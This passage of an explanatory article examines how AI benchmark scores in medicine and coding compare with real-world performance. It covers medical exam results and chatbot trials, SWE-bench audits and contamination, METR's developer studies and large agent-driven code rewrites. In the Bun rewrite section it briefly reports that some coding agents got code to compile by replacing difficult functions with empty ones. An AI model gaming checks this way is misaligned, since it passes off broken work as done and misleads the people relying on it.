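Medical exam scores rose even faster. In December 2022, Google's Med-PaLM scored 67.6% on MedQA, a benchmark in the style of the US Medical Licensing Examination, where the pass mark is about 60%. Its successor reached 86.5% in May 2023. By June 2025, Microsoft's announcement *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) described AI scores on such exams as near-perfect, but added that multiple-choice tests favour memorisation and overstate how competent AI systems are.

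Exam scores do distinguish better models from worse ones. CED Clinic's *General Purpose AI Models Beat Clinical AI Tools in Medical Study* describes a 2026 comparison of three general models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, with two products built for clinicians. The general models scored higher on 500 MedQA questions, and clinicians rated their answers to real queries higher too. So a product built for clinicians doesn't necessarily give better answers than a general chatbot.

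Exam questions, however, come with the relevant facts already selected. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested what happens when ordinary people have to supply those facts themselves. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. The researchers asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine being at home in one of them, work out what might be wrong and decide what to do, such as calling a doctor or going to hospital. They randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots, based on models from OpenAI, Meta and Cohere, or to a control group that could use any source.

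| | Model given the whole scenario | People using a model |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

Chatbot users did no better than the control group on either measure. *Medical chatbots* (2026), a post on the statistics blog StatsChat, discusses whether the problem lay in the questions or the answers. The table suggests it was both. The models alone identified the conditions at least 60 percentage points more often than people using them did. The gap was only about 12 points for the choice of action, which matters more for safety, because the models were often wrong even with all the facts.

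In the university's press release, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, Bean, Rocher and colleagues (2026) explain how the conversations went wrong. Participants often didn't know which details the chatbot needed. Small changes in wording, such as saying that a headache had developed "suddenly", could alter the answer considerably. The chatbots also mixed good suggestions with bad ones, and users struggled to tell them apart. Adam Mahdi, the senior author, told The Star that "medicine is messy, is incomplete" (*Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, 2026), and he had suspected that tidy exam questions were a poor substitute for such conversations.

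The team also found that neither multiple-choice benchmarks nor conversations with simulated patients predicted the failures. This is direct evidence that medical exam scores are a poor guide to how well a chatbot helps the public.

The study's project page says that people are "better off not using chatbots" and that chatbots "still make terrible doctors", but the study's results don't fully support these claims. The first has some support, because the control group identified relevant conditions more often. However, the two groups were about equally good at choosing what to do, and doing "no better than the control group" doesn't necessarily mean doing worse. The second claim is about the job of a doctor, which the study didn't test. The participants were also acting out scenarios instead of describing their own symptoms, and the models dated from 2024. Newer models may ask better follow-up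 questions, but only a new trial with real users could show whether that solves the problem.

### Microsoft's "medical superintelligence"

Microsoft designed a diagnosis test to avoid the weakness of exam questions that supply all the facts. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which uses 304 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2017 and 2025. The doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions, orders tests and commits to a diagnosis. A language model with access to the full case supplies findings only when asked for them. If someone orders a test that the original doctors never performed, the model makes up a plausible result so that a missing result doesn't hint at the diagnosis. Another model compares the diagnosis with the published one,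 and the researchers add up the cost of the tests.

Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play five doctors. One keeps a list of likely diagnoses, another chooses tests, and the others challenge the leading diagnosis, question the expense and check for consistency. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, used alone, listed a reaction to antibiotics as a likely cause, ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. MAI-DxO, which also used o3, asked whether the patient had swallowed sanitiser and reached the correct diagnosis for $795.

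| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO, most accurate version | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The doctors saw only the 56 newest cases, while the AI results cover all 304. The AI systems tended to do better on the newer cases, so this mismatch doesn't explain the gap. Most of the newer cases also appeared after the models' training data ended, so recall is an unlikely explanation.

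The choice of doctors and the limits on them matter more. All 21 were generalists, 17 in primary care and four in hospitals, with a median of 12 years' experience. In practice they would refer many such patients to specialists. The researchers also barred them from using search engines, language models and other online medical sources, because the published cases are online and a search could have turned up the answer. But the rule also removed the references that doctors normally use. The best of the 21 got 41% right, so MAI-DxO outperformed every generalist in the study when they worked without references. The study did not compare it with a specialist or a hospital team.

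The cases also limit what we can conclude from the result. The journal chooses them because they are difficult and instructive, so they include no healthy patients or minor complaints. Nori and colleagues therefore couldn't measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease that isn't there. Avoiding such false diagnoses could matter as much as solving rare cases in a primary care clinic, where many patients have nothing serious.

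The announcement makes stronger claims than the paper about the same results. The paper discusses "superhuman performance", but it calls the comparison with doctors a "first-order approximation" and says that the results don't yet establish that MAI-DxO works in clinical decisions. King and Nori put "medical superintelligence" in the announcement's title and wrote that AI's reasoning exceeds, in many respects, that of "any individual physician". They mentioned that the doctors had no colleagues or textbooks to consult and that the system still needed testing on everyday cases, but they didn't mention that the test included no healthy patients.

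The announcement also leads with the 85% accuracy and then says that MAI-DxO is more cost-effective than doctors, but the version that reached 85.5% cost more than twice as much per case as the doctors. The cheaper version did beat them on both accuracy and cost. Most of the accuracy came from o3, which was already nearly four times as accurate as the average doctor on its own. Adding MAI-DxO mainly produced a large saving on tests.

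The Fortune article *Microsoft claims its AI tool can diagnose complex medical cases* (Mikhail, 2025) wrongly reported that MAI-DxO was trained using the medical licensing exam. Microsoft had mentioned the exam as the sort of test it wanted to move beyond, and MAI-DxO involved no new training of the underlying models.

### Trials with doctors

Giving doctors a model that can outscore them on written cases doesn't necessarily improve their diagnoses. In an early trial, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 doctors to work through cases with or without GPT-4, alongside their usual references. The median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 on its own, with prompts written by the researchers, scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

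The next trial had a better result. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, 92 doctors answered questions about managing patients in five cases based on real encounters. Those with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 points higher than those with only conventional references, but took about two minutes longer per case. Managing a patient often involves weighing several acceptable options, and the model may have helped doctors consider more of them.

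A 2026 rheumatology trial found the reverse. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that Prof. Valmed, a language model certified for medical use in Europe, saved doctors time on each case but did not make their diagnoses more accurate. So whether language models make doctors faster or better seems to depend on the task and the product.

Doctors' distrust of AI advice doesn't appear to be the main obstacle. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty rated AI-generated advice as highly as specialists' advice. They also adopted the recommendations at nearly the same rate, whichever source they believed the advice came from. The study measured whether doctors accepted the advice, not whether it was accurate, and doctors who accept advice so readily may also accept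 bad advice.

Real patient records are a harder test than written cases. M3 Global Research describes a Harvard study, published in *Science* in April 2026, that tested o1-preview on training cases and on the charts of 76 patients from a Boston emergency department. The model's answers included the correct diagnosis or a close equivalent about 80% of the time across the tasks, more often than the doctors' did. The charts had not been simplified for an exam, which makes this much better evidence about diagnosis than a licensing score. But the model worked from records hospital staff had already written, and its answers didn't affect anyone's care. According to OnPage's *AI matched or beat physicians on real-world clinical reasoning*, the researchers called for prospective trials in real care settings.

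In July 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, reported the largest early test in everyday care. It covered 39,849 visits to clinicians, some of whom had an AI tool that checked their decisions and warned them of possible mistakes. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to say later that they felt better. OpenAI helped run the study and made the underlying model, so independent replication would be valuable. Even so, this evidence from real clinics favours AI as an assistant in primary care.

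### Trials with patients

Some researchers have gone further and had patients talk to a chatbot. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms*, summarises a randomised trial of a therapy chatbot by Heinz and colleagues. Among adults with depression, anxiety or a raised risk of an eating disorder, those who used the chatbot improved more than those on a waiting list. This is good evidence that the chatbot was better than waiting, which many people seeking therapy have to do. It doesn't show that the chatbot was as good as a therapist, because no group in the trial saw one.

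Google tested its medical chatbot, AMIE, with 98 patients at a primary care clinic in Boston. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that patients described their symptoms to AMIE up to five days before an appointment, and their doctor received the transcript. AMIE's suggested diagnoses matched the confirmed one in more than half of cases. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) adds that doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one for predefined safety reasons, though they corrected or added to as many as six conversations.

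There were no stops in 98 conversations, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the usual rule of dividing three by the number of cases. A doctor was also watching the chatbot, which isn't the case when people use one at home. The title of Google's announcement, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026), is about a different benefit. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients got on better with their doctors than they would have without AMIE. It does show that a clinic can have a chatbot take histories from real patients under supervision, which neither a licensing exam nor Microsoft's 304 cases could have shown.

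## What do coding benchmark scores say about software work?

Coding tests don't need experts to mark them, because a computer can run a program and check what it does. The early ones resemble programming contests. HumanEval, which OpenAI released in 2021, has 164 short Python problems. For each one, the model writes a function from a description, and a script checks the function's output on a few prepared cases. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, 2026) says that such problems are convenient but only weakly resemble real software development. The prompt contains everything the model needs, whereas a programmer at work may have to find the right few lines among thousands of files.

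Developers usually report these scores as pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts passes the tests. The score depends heavily on k. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has about a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of solving it at least once in ten attempts. Someone using the model without a prepared set of tests wouldn't know which of the ten attempts to keep.

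In March 2024 the start-up Cognition introduced Devin as "the first AI software engineer". Devin is an agent, a language model that can read files, run commands and act on the results over many steps. Cognition's main evidence was a score of 13.86% on part of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports. The best earlier unaided score was 1.96%, so this was a big advance, but Devin still failed about six problems in seven. When researchers at the AI lab Answer.AI gave it 20 tasks of their own, it completed three, failed 14 and had inconclusive results on the other three. By early 2026 leading models solved about 80% of the problems in a cleaned-up version of SWE-bench. The claim that a model is a software engineer is now much more serious, and what the score means matters more.

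### From bug report to test question

SWE-bench takes its tasks from GitHub, a website where many open-source projects keep their code. Someone reports a bug there by opening an "issue". A developer then proposes a code change, called a pull request, which often includes new tests (small programs that check how the code behaves). The project's maintainers review the change and merge it into the main code if they approve. SWE-bench uses issues that developers had already resolved in 12 Python projects, and restores each project to its state just before the fix.

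The agent receives the text of the issue and the old code, and edits the files without access to the tests. A script then runs two sets of tests on the edited code. The first set fails on the old code and passes on the human developer's fix, so it checks whether the bug is fixed. The second set passes before and after the human fix, so it checks whether the agent has broken something else. The agent gets credit only if every test in both sets passes.

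The ground truth for each SWE-bench task is a set of tests that somebody wrote to check one particular solution. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an issue from scikit-learn, a machine learning library, in which a user complains that a function ignores one of its settings. But the hidden test requires a warning in the exact words that the developers had agreed on in a discussion the agent can't read.

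OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the tasks for such problems. Three developers labelled each task, and the most severe label counted. They flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI and SWE-bench's makers removed the flagged tasks, 68.3% of the total, and released 500 of the rest in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one. Part of the rise could have come from easier tasks, but agents also did better within each level of difficulty, so the original benchmark had led people to underestimate what agents could do.

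Most of the 500 tasks are small. The developers estimated that an engineer who could work out the solution would need less than 15 minutes for 196 of them and more than an hour for only 45. OpenAI didn't have engineers attempt the tasks under the agents' conditions, and said only that it would expect a typical engineer to score below 100%. SWE-bench Verified was therefore released without a human baseline, and a score on it can't by itself show that a model is better than average programmers, let alone the best ones.

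The score also depends on the scaffold, the software around the model that finds files for it and runs its commands. On a smaller version of SWE-bench, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a better one. A low score may therefore be due more to the scaffold than to the model.

### What maintainers would merge

Maintainers look for more than whether a change passes the tests. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of how often changes that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests would be good enough to merge. It recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 changes written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nearly all of the changes had passed the hidden tests. METR assumed that maintainers would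 reject any change that failed the tests, after checking a small sample of 27 issues and finding only one exception.

The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written a change. METR mixed in 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had really merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of those. Reviewers differ in taste, and a project's standards can change, so even a good change may not get past a second reviewer. METR therefore used the 68% as a yardstick:

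adjusted acceptance = share of AI changes accepted / share of human changes accepted

If maintainers would accept a model's changes on 34% of the tasks and the human fixes on 68%, the model's adjusted acceptance is 34 / 68, or 50%. A model whose changes they accepted as often as the human fixes would get 100%.

On average, adjusted acceptance was 24.2 percentage points below the score from the automated tests. Without the adjustment the gap was 34.9 points. The averages behind these gaps follow from the two figures. If T is the share of tasks on which the models passed the tests and M is the share on which maintainers accepted their work, then:

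T − M = 34.9 and T − M / 0.68 = 24.2, so M ≈ 23 and T ≈ 58

| | Five models, average | Human fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the hidden tests | about 58% | 100% |
| Accepted by maintainers | about 23% | 68% |
| Accepted, after adjustment | about 33% | 100% |

So maintainers would have merged about four in ten of the AI changes that passed the tests, compared with about seven in ten human ones. The human rate is rather imprecise because it rests on only 47 changes, of which maintainers accepted 32. Its Wilson interval runs from about 54% to 80%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The adjusted gap would be about 15 points at the low end of that interval and 29 at the high end. Either way, a model's test score was well above the share of its work that maintainers would have merged.

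Some rejected changes didn't fix the bug or broke other code. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The mix differed between models. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, for example, many failures shifted from not passing the tests to passing them with poor code, and the next model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, mainly improved code quality. METR also found that acceptance had risen 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this difference mostly disappeared when it looked only at models that were the best of their time, so it is weak evidence that the gap was growing.

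METR cautions that the study doesn't show the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer would read the maintainer's comments and revise. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the rejections. The maintainers worked without the automatic checks they normally run on a change, and they may have recognised some of the old human fixes. The tasks were small, with human fixes averaging about 17 changed lines. The newest model dates from autumn 2025, and later ones may do much better. The study does show that a score of 60% on SWE-bench Verified did not mean that an agent's first drafts would resolve 60% of a project's issues.

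### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% between the summer of 2025 and February 2026. The remaining problems were either very hard or flawed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and a second team checked any flaw they found.

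They judged that 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%) had serious flaws. In 49 problems, the tests required details of the solution that the description never mentioned. One task asks for a change to pylint, a tool that checks Python code, but its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution without a function of that name fails immediately. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description didn't ask for. A task from SymPy, a mathematics library, describes one bug, but the human developer had fixed three at once and the tests cover all three. The other seven had miscellaneous flaws.

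The 59% figure applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, not to all of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI chose those problems because a strong model often failed them, and unfair tests are most likely to turn up among such problems. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If nobody could solve any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, not far above the best score at the time. The audit was also much less likely to find tests that are too easy to pass, because a model would normally have solved those problems, so the reviewers would not have seen them.

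### Remembered answers

OpenAI then noticed that its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve fairly. One came from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The tests for that problem require a new setting called `edit_only`, which the problem description doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the correct suggestion that this setting might have been added in about Django 4.1, which apparently came from Django's public release notes. If recall explains all 31 solutions, it added 6.2 points to GPT-5.2's score, about as much as the best score had risen in six months.

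To see how widespread this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about every task. GPT-5 was given the task, the human fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to draw details out of each model by varying its approach. A separate model judged how much each answer revealed. For the strongest cases, a further check made sure that GPT-5 hadn't leaked the answer, and people reviewed the examples OpenAI published.

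All three models could reproduce details of some tasks. Given a fragment of one task's description, GPT-5.2 wrote out the exact condition that the human developer had added to Django's login code. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that a fix to the astronomy library Astropy had changed, and quoted a comment from the old code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash described a bug and its fix when given only the task's ID number.

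These examples prove that the models had been exposed to the benchmark problems, but they don't show how much this raised each model's score. A model that can recite a fix under persistent questioning may still work out the solution itself in an ordinary test, and OpenAI doesn't publish a score corrected for recall. OpenAI did find that models that had seen a problem were more likely to solve it, especially when the description left out something the tests required. It stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

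### SWE-Bench Pro and the withdrawn recommendation

SWE-Bench Pro has longer and more realistic tasks than SWE-bench Verified, but both benchmarks take their tasks from the history of real projects and grade them with hidden tests. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI audited this benchmark too, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports the results. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each one by running the tests and reading the project's code, and a researcher then made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task. The review by agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

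"Broken" covers faults that push the score in opposite directions:

| Fault | Effect on the score | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand one particular solution | Lowers it | Correct work fails |
| Description omits something the tests require | Lowers it | The agent has to guess |
| Description points to the wrong behaviour | Lowers it | Following instructions leads to failure |
| Tests check too little | Raises it | Incomplete work passes |
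| Model has seen the task or its fix | Raises it | Recall can replace problem solving |

The first four rows are OpenAI's main categories for SWE-Bench Pro, and three of them make models look worse than they are. The agents named tests that check too little as the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks and the engineers in 9.4%, the biggest disagreement between the two reviews. OpenAI also found contamination, but less often and in milder forms than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word.

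The best model's score of 80.3% amounts to 587 solved tasks. By the engineers' count, only 482 tasks are sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 of the broken ones, whether through lenient tests, lucky guesses or recall. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the broken tasks are impossible, and adding 30 points to the score to correct for unfair tasks would therefore be badly wrong.

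Models got much better at SWE-Bench Pro in those eight months, although nobody can say exactly how much better. The benchmark's faults were there from the start, so they can't explain all of the 57-point rise. Even if the best model went from passing none of the 249 broken tasks to passing all of them, that would account for only 34 points, so at least 23 must have come from tasks that the engineers didn't judge broken. Some of that gain could still reflect contamination, but OpenAI's checks suggest that this was a smaller problem here.

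### Does the skill carry over to other coding?

A model can also improve on a benchmark because its developers trained it for that kind of task. Shibaev and colleagues tested whether such training helps with other programming tasks. They took seven public models that other groups had trained on records of agents resolving issues and compared each with the model it was built from. All of the new tasks came from Django, which supplies 46% of SWE-bench Verified, so the code should have been familiar to the models.

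The three kinds of task were writing a missing piece of code from its description, completing a half-written piece, and finding and repairing a piece that the researchers had deliberately damaged. The researchers checked the answers with Django's own tests. Training for SWE-bench brought little or no improvement on these tasks, or on LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest-style problems. The researchers also trained models on each of the three Django tasks in turn, and the gains were mostly limited to the task used for training.

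These were small open models with at most about 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), working without the scaffold used by agents tested on SWE-bench. The result is good evidence against calling a specially trained small model better at coding in general. It is much weaker evidence about the leading commercial models, because they train on a far wider range of material. Shibaev and colleagues agree that recent generations of those models have clearly improved at many kinds of programming.

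They also trace how one company's claim grew. The Chinese developer Qwen reported its Qwen3-Coder model's results on eight coding benchmarks, five of which involved resolving issues much as SWE-bench does. Qwen summarized the results as "exceptional performance in both coding and agentic tasks". A marketing company then compared the model's 67% on SWE-bench with 54.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and wrote on its blog that Chinese models "aren't just competing—they're winning". It had turned a lead over one American model on one type of task into a claim about national industries.

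### METR's 2025 trial

Randomised trials can measure directly whether AI helps programmers. METR ran an influential trial between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from projects they already worked on, most of which would take an hour or two. METR then randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Because the developers chose the tasks before they knew which ones would allow AI, the two groups of tasks should have been about equally hard.

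Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). Fortune reported that the finding surprised both the researchers and the developers. Even after finishing, the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, according to a review of research on coding tools (Dubach, 2026). Enthusiastic accounts from users are therefore weak evidence of time saved, even when the users are experts.

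Models at the time could solve roughly half of SWE-bench Verified on their own. METR's later study of maintainers helps explain how both results could be true, since code that passes tests may still need a lot of work before an experienced developer will accept it. The trial was narrow, though, because the developers knew their projects very well, which leaves less for an assistant to add, and the result applies to tools from early 2025.

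### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and more developers. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why METR no longer trusted the results. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusing easier.

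In the raw results from METR (2026), ten developers who had also been in the first trial took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result would establish a speed-up even if the trial had gone smoothly.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them 20. Another completed none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. Others ran several agents at once, or worked on something else while they waited, and then couldn't say how long a task had taken.

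If developers hold back the tasks on which they expect AI to help most, the trial will tend to understate the benefit. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis of METR's data, gives this some support. It estimated a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample and 12% on tasks for which the developers had predicted a large benefit. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

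People still quoted a firm number. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, corrected online posts that said METR had now found an 18% productivity boost. The posters had taken the figure for ten developers, dropped its interval and ignored METR's warning. People also kept citing the 19% slowdown as current after the tools had changed.

### More code, but how much more software?

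Studies of whole companies avoid some of these problems because nobody has to agree to work without AI. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026) used an analytics company's data on 300 million work events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. They compared the change in output at firms that had just adopted an AI tool with the change over the same period at firms that hadn't yet adopted one. This comparison works only if output in the two groups would otherwise have changed similarly, which they argue is plausible because the timing of adoption often depended on things like security reviews and legal approval.

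Chen and Stratton found that after firms adopted coding agents, their developers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. The number of tasks and projects that firms marked as complete rose only slightly. Chance could explain those increases, and Chen and Stratton could rule out an increase of more than 12%. Code review seems to have been the bottleneck. Reviews took longer, drew more comments and more often led to revisions, which fits METR's finding that maintainers would send back much of the agents' work.

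A simple formula, known as Amdahl's law, shows why faster coding may have a modest effect. If coding takes up a share f of the work and becomes s times as fast, while everything else stays the same, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Dubach estimates that writing code makes up 25 to 35% of software development. If f is 0.3, doubling the speed of coding makes the whole process only 18% faster, and even instant coding would make it only 43% faster. If the 30% increase in code means that coding became 1.3 times as fast, the formula gives an overall gain of about 7%. Chen and Stratton's data are consistent with a gain of that size, but also with no gain.

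The firms may well have produced somewhat more software, so the headline of Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) understates the study's result. Chen and Stratton also found no sign that agents had reduced employment. They could rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in firms' total staff, but their less precise estimate for engineers allows a fall of up to 13.8%.

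Another study found larger gains. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* summarises research by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, who compared developers with and without AI tools. Coding activity rose by up to 180% with the tools, but the number of projects rose by 50% and releases by 30%. More apps also reached the app stores, with no matching rise in downloads or user reviews. One likely reason these gains were larger than Chen and Stratton's is that Chen and Stratton averaged over everyone at a firm that adopted the tools, including people who hardly used them. In both studies, the gain in finished software was smaller than the gain in code.

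### Rewriting Bun

Some of the most impressive deployment evidence comes from single projects. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used agents to translate Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the agents translated 535,496 lines in 11 days for about $165,000 at list prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Anthropic owns Bun, and Sumner used a pre-release version of its Claude Fable 5 model.

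Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, then tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each piece of work, one copy wrote the code and at least two others looked for mistakes. The reviewers saw only the change and were told to assume it was wrong. Another copy then made the corrections. The agents in METR's maintainer study had no such feedback.

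Early on, some agents interfered with one another's files. Others got the code to compile by replacing difficult functions with empty ones. Sumner changed the agents' instructions instead of repairing the code by hand. He merged the new version once Bun's existing tests passed on every platform, and checked that the agents hadn't skipped or deleted any. The roughly 60,000 tests contained more than a million individual checks.

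Even so, the tests missed 19 known regressions that Sumner lists, meaning features that worked in the old version but broke in the new one. All have since been fixed. One came from a line that looked almost the same in both languages. Zig always runs an instruction placed inside an `assert` check, but Rust leaves `debug_assert!` out of release builds, so the instruction inside it was lost too. However, the new version also fixed 128 bugs that were still present in the old one.

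Anthropic started shipping the rewritten Bun inside its coding product, Claude Code, in June. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) confirmed this by searching his own copy of Claude Code and finding the names of 563 Rust files. Software that runs on a very large number of machines is much stronger evidence than a benchmark score, but this is evidence about one kind of job, supervised by an engineer who had written the first version of the program himself.

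### One engineer and 800,000 lines

In September 2026 GitHub described an even larger rewrite. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, says agents rebuilt the software that runs GitHub's coding agent as 800,000 lines of Rust, a project the company couldn't have afforded before. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that it took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the models cost about $120,000 and that Stephen Toub spent three weeks on the project, and it cites his estimate that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. The team replaced one component at a time while continuing to release new versions.

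GitHub promoted the project on social media as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, calls this true in a narrow sense. Toub drove the work, but colleagues reviewed it and built the parts that connect the new software to other programs. Jovanović admits using a similar headline for a video. GitHub's slogan is less inflated than the claims about Devin, because the software works and the slogan mainly leaves out the colleagues' contributions.

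Rewriting existing software suits agents unusually well. Engineer's Codex points out that the old program serves as a specification, so an agent can keep checking whether the new one does the same thing. In this respect, a rewrite is like a very large SWE-bench task with far better tests. With new software, somebody first has to decide what it should do, and there may be no test for whether a screen is pleasant to use or a feature is worth having. Companies are also more likely to publicize a rewrite that succeeded than one they abandoned, so these cases show what agents can do but not how often such projects succeed.

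Agents can also build new products, not just copy existing programs. OpenAI describes one that three engineers started from an empty repository, with agents writing the code. After five months it had about a million lines, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. That is a remarkable amount of code for three people. But lines and pull requests are the measures that rose most at the firms Chen and Stratton studied, where finished work rose much less. To judge how much useful software the three engineers produced, one would want to know who uses it and how well it works.

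## Which errors recur when machines are compared with people?

Comparisons between machines and people go wrong in similar ways in fields as different as chess and radiology. Most of the errors below can favour either side, and a single comparison often contains several.

| Error | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak or unrepresentative comparison group | The people tested are unlike the people readers have in mind | GPT-4's "top 10%" on the bar exam was its rank among February candidates, many of them retaking the exam |
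| Average person treated as "humans" | A score above the average becomes a win over everyone | On its revised measure, CheXNet beat the average of four radiologists but not the best one |
| Unequal conditions | One side has more time, better tools or more context | The doctors compared with Microsoft's MAI-DxO could not look anything up |
| Switch of metric | The winner depends on which measure the researchers report | CheXNet's lead over all four radiologists disappeared when its makers switched to F1 scores |
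| Missing uncertainty | A gap that chance could produce counts as a lead | Some reports of the MASAI trial gave a 12% fall in interval cancers without the confidence interval |
| Best of many attempts | A system's best try stands in for its usual one | A coding model with a 30% chance of solving a problem has a 97% chance if it gets ten tries |
| Answers seen in training | A score reflects recall as well as skill | GPT-5.2 could write out part of a fix that SWE-bench Verified was testing |
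| Conditions dropped in retelling | People repeat the result without the set-up | AlphaZero's "four hours" of training used 5,000 chips to generate practice games |

Two famous comparisons, one about photographs and one about reading, combine several of these errors.

### ImageNet and the 5% human error

The yearly ImageNet contest asked programs to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, including more than 120 breeds of dog. A program could name five categories for each photograph and got credit if one was right. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), Russakovsky and colleagues describe testing people on the same task. They showed each photograph beside the full list of categories, with 13 example images per category. Untrained people often missed the right category because they didn't know it existed, so the team relied on two annotators who practised first.

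The first annotator practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 from the test set. The second practised on only 100 and labelled 258. They averaged about one image a minute. The table compares them with GoogLeNet, the program that won in 2014.

| Human baseline | Human error | GoogLeNet's error on the same images |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator, 1,500 images | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Second annotator, 258 images | 12.0% | 5.8% |
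| Correct if either annotator was right, 204 images | 2.4% | 4.9% |

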